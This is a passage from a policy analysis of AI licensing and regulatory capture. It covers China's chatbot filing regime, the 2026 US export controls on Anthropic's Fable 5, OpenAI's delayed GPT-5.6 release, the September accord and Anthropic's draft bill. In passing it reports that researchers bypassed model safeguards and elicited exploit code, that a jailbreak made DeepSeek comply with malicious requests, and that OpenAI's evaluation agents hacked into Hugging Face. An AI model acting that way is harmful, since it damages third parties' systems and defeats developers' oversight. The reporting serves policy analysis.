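Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to companies instead of models, once a measure such as a company's yearly spending on AI research or computation passed a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, and their risky products also change quickly. The rules would cover whatever such a company did at the frontier, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. A regulator could act without first settling what counts as training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, so their argument doesn't favour a licence for large companies over a duty to publish.

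This approach has a clear advantage for market entry, because a start-up with little money needs no permission, however it trains its models, and the companies that do need it can afford the cost. The Warren–Graham bill's licence for dominant platforms has the same advantage. But a spending threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Such a company might distil a rival's system or modify an open-weight one for a few million dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses should still have some role.

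Lawmakers also have to define spending carefully. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation towards its thresholds, so a company just below a threshold could become subject to the heavier rules by investing more in safety. Excluding that spending would remove the problem but would give companies a reason to label ordinary development as safety work.

Whether a law requires a developer to meet two thresholds or just one can matter more than the amounts. The FRONTIER Act puts a developer above the lowest tier only if both its revenue and its spending are high. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit and no assessor, even if its model were the most capable in the world. Anthropic's version applies if either revenue or spending is high, so it would cover that laboratory once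 it had spent more than $1 billion on research and development and trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. A newcomer with that much money can afford an audit, so Anthropic's wording would cover such laboratories with little harm to entry.

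## Approval systems in force: China and the United States

Two governments have made AI developers wait for approval. China has done so since August 2023 through a standing procedure for public chatbots and similar services. The United States did so in June 2026 through an order to one company and a request to another. Both governments can delay the launch of a finished product, but neither licenses frontier training.

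### What a Chinese service has to pass

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers almost any chatbot open to the public. Officials call this "filing", but it works as a licence because a company must complete it before launch and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can reject it. A company may train a model of any size, or use one internally, without approval.

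The provider first tests its own service or hires someone to do it. A technical document known as TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks to test for. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. These are some of the main tests:

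| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, read by people | 1,000 answers | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

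The provider sends its results to the provincial office of the regulator, which tests the model with its own questions before the national office decides. The Interim Measures set no deadline. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that a company in Hangzhou had failed its first attempt without learning clearly why. It adjusted its model partly by guesswork and passed the second time, after a process that took months. Although the public standard was detailed, it did not fully describe the actual test.

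### Hundreds of approvals

The first approvals came within weeks of the rules. The recipients included Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, and the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan. Baichuan was less than five months old. The regulator counted 302 services that had completed filing by the end of 2024, and more than 700 by the end of 2025. A company that only connects its product to an approved model can follow a simpler process and register with the local office, and 105 products had done so by the end of 2024.

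These numbers rule out the strongest version of the entrenchment argument, that an approval requirement leaves the market to a few very large firms. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, became one of China's leading developers under this system. But the regulator counts services, not firms, and does not publish how many applicants failed or how many firms never applied. Many of the approved services are also specialised products for banks, schools or hospitals, so the total provides little evidence about entry into frontier training.

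China's rules most clearly exclude foreign models. Under TC260-003, a provider that builds on another company's model must use one that has completed filing. A Chinese start-up therefore could not legally offer the public a chatbot built on GPT-4, whatever precautions it took. This shelters Chinese model developers from foreign competition and gives downstream firms fewer models to choose from. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in mainland China anyway.

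Much of the required work is controlling content. TC260-003 requires at least 50 test questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the others. Some of this work protects people, for example from models that discriminate against job applicants. In its introduction, TC260-003 also tells providers to watch for models that could copy themselves or help people write malware or make biological weapons. None of the 31 listed risks is specifically about these dangers, so a company can pass without spending much on them.

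In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the US Department of Commerce, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of a rival government, and it tested downloaded copies of the model, without any filters that DeepSeek may run on its own service. Still, the result fits the theoretical prediction that firms facing a fixed checklist spend on what the examiner measures.

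### Nineteen days without Fable

The American sequence began with an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and has the NSA's director decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) says that none of this authorises a mandatory licence. An earlier draft reportedly included a 90-day review, which the administration shelved in May after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Free to Build* (2026).

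On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

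This was a licence in the strict sense, because foreign access without permission became unlawful, but it bound only one company. Commerce regularly sends such private letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce had never before treated an AI model as a controlled item. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

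On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days off the market.

### OpenAI's wait

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that customers needed government clearance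 to use the model.

CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the release a "green light", but a White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted."

The official may well be right about the law, but de facto licensing does not need a formal permit. OpenAI had planned an open launch, held it back at the government's request, and went ahead once officials were satisfied. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, had already reached this conclusion by 29 June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). He treats the request to OpenAI as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic.

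The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the government's programme voluntary in name only. OpenAI explained that a limited launch was the best route to a wide one within weeks, a reason a company could also give for any licence application.

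### Whether the danger justified the orders

The government had a serious reason to act. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so anyone who fully bypassed them would have Mythos 5's capabilities. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of them, and US officials feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia might misuse advanced models, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. If officials could not yet tell how serious the bypass was, a temporary suspension gave them time to find out.

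The Center for American Progress concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person in every country.

Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If this is right, attackers lost little that they could not get elsewhere when Fable 5 was removed. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has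 not published its own assessment, so outsiders cannot check which side judged the bypass correctly.

Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, and that recalling a model whenever someone finds a narrow bypass would halt nearly all frontier releases.

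Critics also feared favouritism. The Department of War had named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. The later request to OpenAI weakens that suspicion, but only Anthropic received a binding order. The Center for American Progress points out that a president with this power could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. A published standard would make such abuse easier to detect, though it would not prevent it.

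A check before release would also miss some accidents. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into the company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI's researchers later traced this to AI agents that were evaluating an unreleased model as early as May. The model had not reached the stage at which the June order offers a review, so preventing this kind of harm would require conditions on testing and internal use.

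### A rulebook for the companies in the room

The administration announced in early August that it had finished the framework the June order called for, but declined to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed it at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already submitted edits to a draft in July. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

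Its contents are known only through people familiar with it. According to Nolan, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment, where even the developer's employees may have limited access. A mix of officials conducts the review, and no single agency is in charge.

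Accounts of smaller companies' involvement differ. Forlini's sources said a variety of them attended the August meeting, while a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. A White House official said the administration was consulting many more firms than the three largest laboratories. Companies that were not invited cannot read the rules.

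Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, so a company trying to catch up could release one without waiting for review. But customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has checked, and some open-weight developers fear this more than they value the exemption. The Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most would also go unreviewed.

### Spending without a known standard

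Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models. In late June, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a frontier model approved. CAISI staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period, and officials had dismissed the unit's new head within days of hiring him.

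If a developer doesn't know which tests officials want, the prospect of approval can give it no reason to spend on testing. Suppose that releasing a model on time is worth $200 million, and that a $20 million testing programme would raise the chance of approval on time from 50% to 90%. A developer that knows which programme officials want spends $20 million for an expected gain of $80 million. Now suppose that four programmes look equally plausible and only one will satisfy officials. Choosing one at random brings an expected gain of $20 million, which is the same as its cost. Paying for all four costs $80 million, which also equals the expected gain.

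A developer that can ask officials which programme they want recovers the full $60 million net gain. OpenAI had engineers in Washington and, like Anthropic and Google, had commented on the draft framework. A newcomer without those contacts would have to guess. An unpublished standard can therefore be an entry barrier even if applying is free, and it gives developers as much reason to spend on access to officials as on safety.

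Uncertainty can also lead a developer to do more than any published minimum would have required, if it expects stronger safeguards always to improve its chances of approval. An authority also has good reason to keep some test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to pass known ones, and questions about cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous. But it can still publish the subjects, the pass mark and how long it will take to decide. China publishes the subjects and the pass mark in detail.

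Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public before the framework was finished, although Ball had expected the government to refuse every general release until it had a standard. Both releases followed private talks, from which other developers learned little. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, reports that Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks but did not describe them. Altman expected the next review to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process, which gives it another advantage over entrants.

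### Safety work before and after the orders

Anthropic made the best-documented change. After the June order, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier now stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If weaker models could already do everything the technique allowed, as Anthropic maintains, the classifier was closer to compliance spending than to safety investment. It would be more valuable if the technique might also have enabled something worse.

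In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic also promises government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, its own staff to work beside them, and computing power for their research. The company has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. A shared scale could make later decisions more predictable for every developer, including those that did not help write it.

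Much of the known safety work came before the government intervened. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before its release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, for automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. At a hypothetical price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. OpenAI did this work before the limited preview began, so the wait for approval did not cause it.

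The expectation of government scrutiny might have led both companies to spend more on safety. Anthropic had been in talks with officials for about ten weeks by the end of June, so the talks began well before Fable's launch. Both companies also had commercial and legal reasons to prevent misuse. Every similar American developer expected the same scrutiny, so nobody can say how much the two companies would have spent without it.

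### Delay, rivals and new money

The interruptions were short, but Ball argues that a developer recovers a large part of a frontier model's cost in the first few months, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. If a model earns most of its profit evenly over four months, GPT-5.6's 13-day wait would cost about 11% of that profit, Fable's 19 days about 16%, and a full 30-day review 25%. These are upper estimates, because OpenAI had some customers during the preview and both companies continued to sell older models.

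Other companies could have won customers from Fable during the 19 days it was unavailable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight models remained available throughout, although OpenAI's newest model was also restricted for most of the second half of that period. There are no public figures on how many customers moved or whether they came back. Foreign customers who lost Fable overnight might also have become warier of relying on any American model, an effect that could take years to appear in sales.

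Ball also feared that long restrictions would frighten the investors who pay for data centres. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were still spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure at the end of September. But the restrictions had ended in early July, so investors never faced the long restrictions Ball described.

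New firms could still raise money. In the week of the August meeting, four senior Google researchers left to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments. Nolan lists Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures and Google's parent, Alphabet, among its backers. Alphabet is also providing computing power for at least the first year. An approval system is least likely to hurt famous founders with such a partner, so their success is weak evidence of how a start-up would fare if it had to find both money and computing power on its own.

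Other events make the effects on entry and investment even harder to isolate. Anthropic was fighting its supply-chain designation in court, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies. With so few frontier developers and only six months of experience, any of these events could explain a change in releases or funding.

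### The September accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. It does not make any release depend on government approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
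- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Unlike the June order, the accord covers training and dangers other than cyberattacks. But it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. An auditor whom the developer chooses and can replace has a weak incentive to report bad news, the problem that Bova and colleagues' vigilant payment was meant to solve. The accord also sets no limit on speed, as Gan notes.

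AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord's signatories have written rules they already satisfy. The accord suggests that its measures might eventually become law, which would require smaller competitors and open-weight developers to build teams and committees that the largest companies already have. The article also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the laboratories' safety campaign a "moat" against competitors.

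The charge overstates the current accord's effect, because the accord imposes no duties on anyone who did not sign. The signatories agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so they may not have had both already. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the accord leads them to hire auditors they would not otherwise have hired, it will have increased their spending on oversight without restricting entry. If Congress later makes the same structure compulsory, the effect on entrants will depend mainly on how large a company must be before the requirement applies.

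### A standing procedure or a negotiation

The table compares what a developer could know in advance under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Published standard | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Required before public launch | Yes, though officials also ask their own questions | No deadline, often months |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence required for foreign access | None | Unknown in advance, 18 days until lifted |
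| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Government request | None | Unknown in advance, 13 days |
| August framework | Voluntary | Not public | Up to 30 days |
| September accord | Voluntary | Public text, no audit standard yet | No approval needed |

The American negotiations were faster than China's procedure often is, and officials could adapt their demands to a danger they had just discovered. A standing procedure would probably have had no test for the bypass that Amazon found. But the speed depended on attention from cabinet members. Altman dealt with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, who could not negotiate individually with hundreds of applicants. China's system has handled hundreds because most of the work follows a written checklist.

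The checklist has its own drawback, since it directs spending towards whatever it contains. An American standard limited to cyberattacks could likewise draw effort away from biological risks or loss of control. If the standard were published, outsiders could see the omission and argue for a correction, and a newcomer could budget for the tests before raising money.

Negotiated rules can also change without notice. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, cited in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules. A developer has less reason to spend several years building a safety programme if the next official may want something else.

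The Commerce Department could reduce the uncertainty before Congress legislates. Mayer Brown notes that the department could publish a control in an existing category of the export regulations once it has worked out which technical features of a model concern it. Every developer would then know when it needed a licence. The courts might still decide that the department has no power to require a licence for remote access. The customer with employees in Canada has already challenged the department's authority, and a bill before Congress would grant that power explicitly.

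## What developers say and do about licensing

While American officials negotiated over individual models, the companies that build them were asking Congress for permanent rules. Their motives are hard to judge, because a company could ask for much the same law whether it feared careless rivals or new ones. The companies' safety promises, their conduct when no law binds them, and the details of the laws they draft help distinguish the two.

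### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Race models predict that a developer will take fewer precautions when its rivals do, and OpenAI's safety policy allows for this. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

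The clause is evidence of what OpenAI expects from competition, but not evidence that a rival's carelessness has ever led OpenAI to weaken its safeguards. The clause might even discourage carelessness, since a rival that skipped safeguards for a quick advantage could lose that advantage once OpenAI weakened its own. But the public would then face risks from two less careful developers instead of one.

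Anthropic withdrew a stronger promise in February 2026, when it released a new version of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes outsiders who saw the change as a broken commitment, some of whom concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

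The executive's explanation fits the case for licensing, which predicts that a company will not promise to pause alone if it cannot trust its rivals to pause too. But Anthropic also had a growing business to protect. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company's annualized revenue reached $65 billion in August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. This growth made a pause more expensive, regardless of how careful other developers were. If competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should be willing to accept a strict pause rule that binds every developer.

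### Delays that no law required

Both companies have since slowed down without a licence requiring them to. After its AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, while the company began monitoring its models' written reasoning more closely and made it harder for models under test to reach the internet. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

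Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the safety work was unfinished in January.

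These delays contradict the claim that competition prevents developers from slowing down. But they have been short, and OpenAI's two delays followed a public embarrassment and a failed test. A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems may lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has commercial reasons to fix that kind of fault. The delays are weaker evidence of how developers would respond to dangers that customers never see.

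Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as his company has promised to wait on its own. A race model would predict that gap, but a company might also choose 14 days to gain a reputation for caution without much delay.

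Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how competition for staff can increase safety work. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, those companies become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Most of the economic models omit this effect because they assume that firms compete only for customers or for a prize. If scarce engineers care about catastrophic risks, they can punish a careless developer by refusing to work for it, even when its customers would not punish it. A licence that left only one or two employers at the frontier would weaken that pressure.

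The evidence for this effect is one executive's account of his own company. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that candidates might praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance.

### What Amodei asks the government to do

Until 2026, Anthropic mainly supported laws that require developers to publish their safety practices. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive wrote that adopting rules earlier might have created pointless compliance work while missing the real dangers. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could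 speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw any model that posed unacceptable risks.

This is close to a release licence. The main difference is that the developer might not have to wait for explicit approval. Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which offers legislators several ways to stop a dangerous model. Under one option, an agency could ban further releases until the developer had corrected a violation. Under another, the agency would have to sue and let a court decide. The framework would hold models of equal capability to the same standard, so that an official could not favour one company.

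In September the proposals grew to include the pace of development. Amodei (2026) argued for pacing it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out, that step lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

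The November essay outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a way to pace development across the whole frontier. The argument for making these compulsory is that a single developer can undermine a voluntary agreement. If four developers agree to wait 60 days and a fifth refuses, the fifth gains 60 days on each of them, and they all have a reason to leave the agreement. A law binds the fifth developer too. Companies also don't have to guess whether the others are complying, if the evaluators can see what happens inside each one.

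Amodei sharply distinguishes frontier models from their uses. In the June essay, he worried more that regulators would delay new medicines and other AI products than that they would overlook those products' dangers. His proposals would therefore leave most downstream firms under the rules that already apply to their industries.

### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied "go ahead" to the September essay. In his post, which Townhall (2026) quotes at length, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and say their lead is growing. He said they can stop without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He added that they would have selfish reasons to stop, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable models.

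If Sacks is right about those incentives, a law would add little safety but give the two companies several commercial advantages. They could coordinate without fear of antitrust law, evaluators close to them would police competitors that are not at the frontier, and an approval process would replace product liability. He concluded that companies that refuse to slow down until they get their preferred law are seeking regulatory capture. In August he had also attacked the idea of an AI agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn reports that Sacks expected such an agency to create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the US against China.

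Anthropic's market lead is a good reason for suspicion, because a leader that persuades everyone to slow down keeps its lead for longer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

Sacks's argument is weaker where he treats two leaders as one. Each can fear the other however far behind the rest are, and in Gan's model even two developers race much faster than they would under a common rule. Sacks suggests that the companies simply agree not to build superintelligence, but antitrust law may restrict such an agreement between competitors. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust already discourages safety cooperation, and that a coordinated pause is the kind of cooperation most likely to raise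 legal concerns. A government rule on the pace of development would avoid this problem because the companies would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement.

The queue he describes is a real danger under a licence that covers every AI product, as the months of waiting in China suggest, but it is less likely under a rule for a handful of developers. Kahn points to San Francisco's restaurants, which face more regulation than AI companies do at the federal level and still number more than 3,000. The comparison is more useful for downstream firms than for frontier training, which few companies can afford even without licensing.

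### Who would be exempt

Amodei responded to the accusation of regulatory capture in an August post on X. He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the revenue exemption in California's SB 53 and said Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in an earlier California bill. The company had also asked for more rigorous tests of frontier models than of weaker ones. The limits on pace that he prefers would slow only the development of the very best models and let developers that are catching up continue.

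The last of these is his best answer. A rule that restricts the leader but not its followers would reduce the leader's advantage, which is the opposite of what a company seeking protection should want. It would also create a safety problem, since a follower could reach the frontier without having done the same safety work. The rule would have to apply to the follower as soon as it reached the frontier.

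Exempting start-ups is much weaker evidence of good faith. In an earlier statement on American leadership in AI, Amodei wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups work with Anthropic and that damaging them would make no sense for the company. That is true, but most of them are its customers, and a developer that cared only about profit would also want many firms buying its models and few rivals training their own. How a proposal treats a company that might take those customers away is the evidence that matters.

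The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would strangle such companies because only rich, established firms could bear the burden. Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt a small newcomer, but not a well-funded challenger that spends heavily on research before earning much revenue.

Anthropic's framework could also affect challengers below the threshold, because it would require covered developers to watch for unauthorised distillation of their models and would create channels for reporting it to the government and to one another. The measure has a safety purpose, since copying can spread dangerous capabilities without the original safeguards. It would also obstruct one of the cheapest ways for an entrant to catch up, which would benefit incumbents even if the copied model were harmless.

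### The draft bill

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had shown a draft federal bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would register with the department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

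The loudest criticism came from people who wanted stricter rules. Mowshowitz quotes many of them in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that Commerce would have to show why no milder measure could prevent the catastrophe, while the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also stop states from suspending a dangerous model. He thought the country would be less protected with the bill than without it. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, noted that Anthropic's June framework had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's proposals. He judged the draft weaker than those proposals.

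Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the bill pretty reasonable and preferring its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he thought that without licensing, auditors would compete for clients by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which said developers could write their own safety standards and later relax them.

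Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and did not contain everything the company wanted. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he promised to revise the section on state laws and said the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also pointed to provisions that critics had overlooked, which would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, and would preserve the government's export controls and other national security powers.

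The Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days without publishing a standard, which gives the company an unusual reason to want a judge involved. Bullock accepted that emergency powers are the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. Mowshowitz replied that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. A compromise would be to let an official suspend a model immediately for a few days, with the suspension lapsing unless a court renewed it. Anthropic's June framework included a similar option.

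The draft bill is poor evidence for the kind of capture Sacks describes. A company trying to keep out newcomers would want a demanding licence that only it could obtain, but critics say this bill demands too little. The bill fits better with a company that supports rules in general and softens those that could stop its own work.

### What policy experts said about capture

In an earlier study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as regulatory capture in the United States, which companies influence policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too much over others. They were more concerned about weak rules than the debate over licensing might suggest.

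The table shows the channels of influence that they mentioned most often.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and the public can learn | 9 |
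| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people and firms | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping what journalists report | 7 |

These numbers are counts of the experts who raised each channel and do not measure how much influence the channel has. Seventeen experts are too few to represent everyone in AI policy, and they spoke before the events of 2026. The study shows what informed observers had noticed, but it cannot establish that any particular rule resulted from capture.

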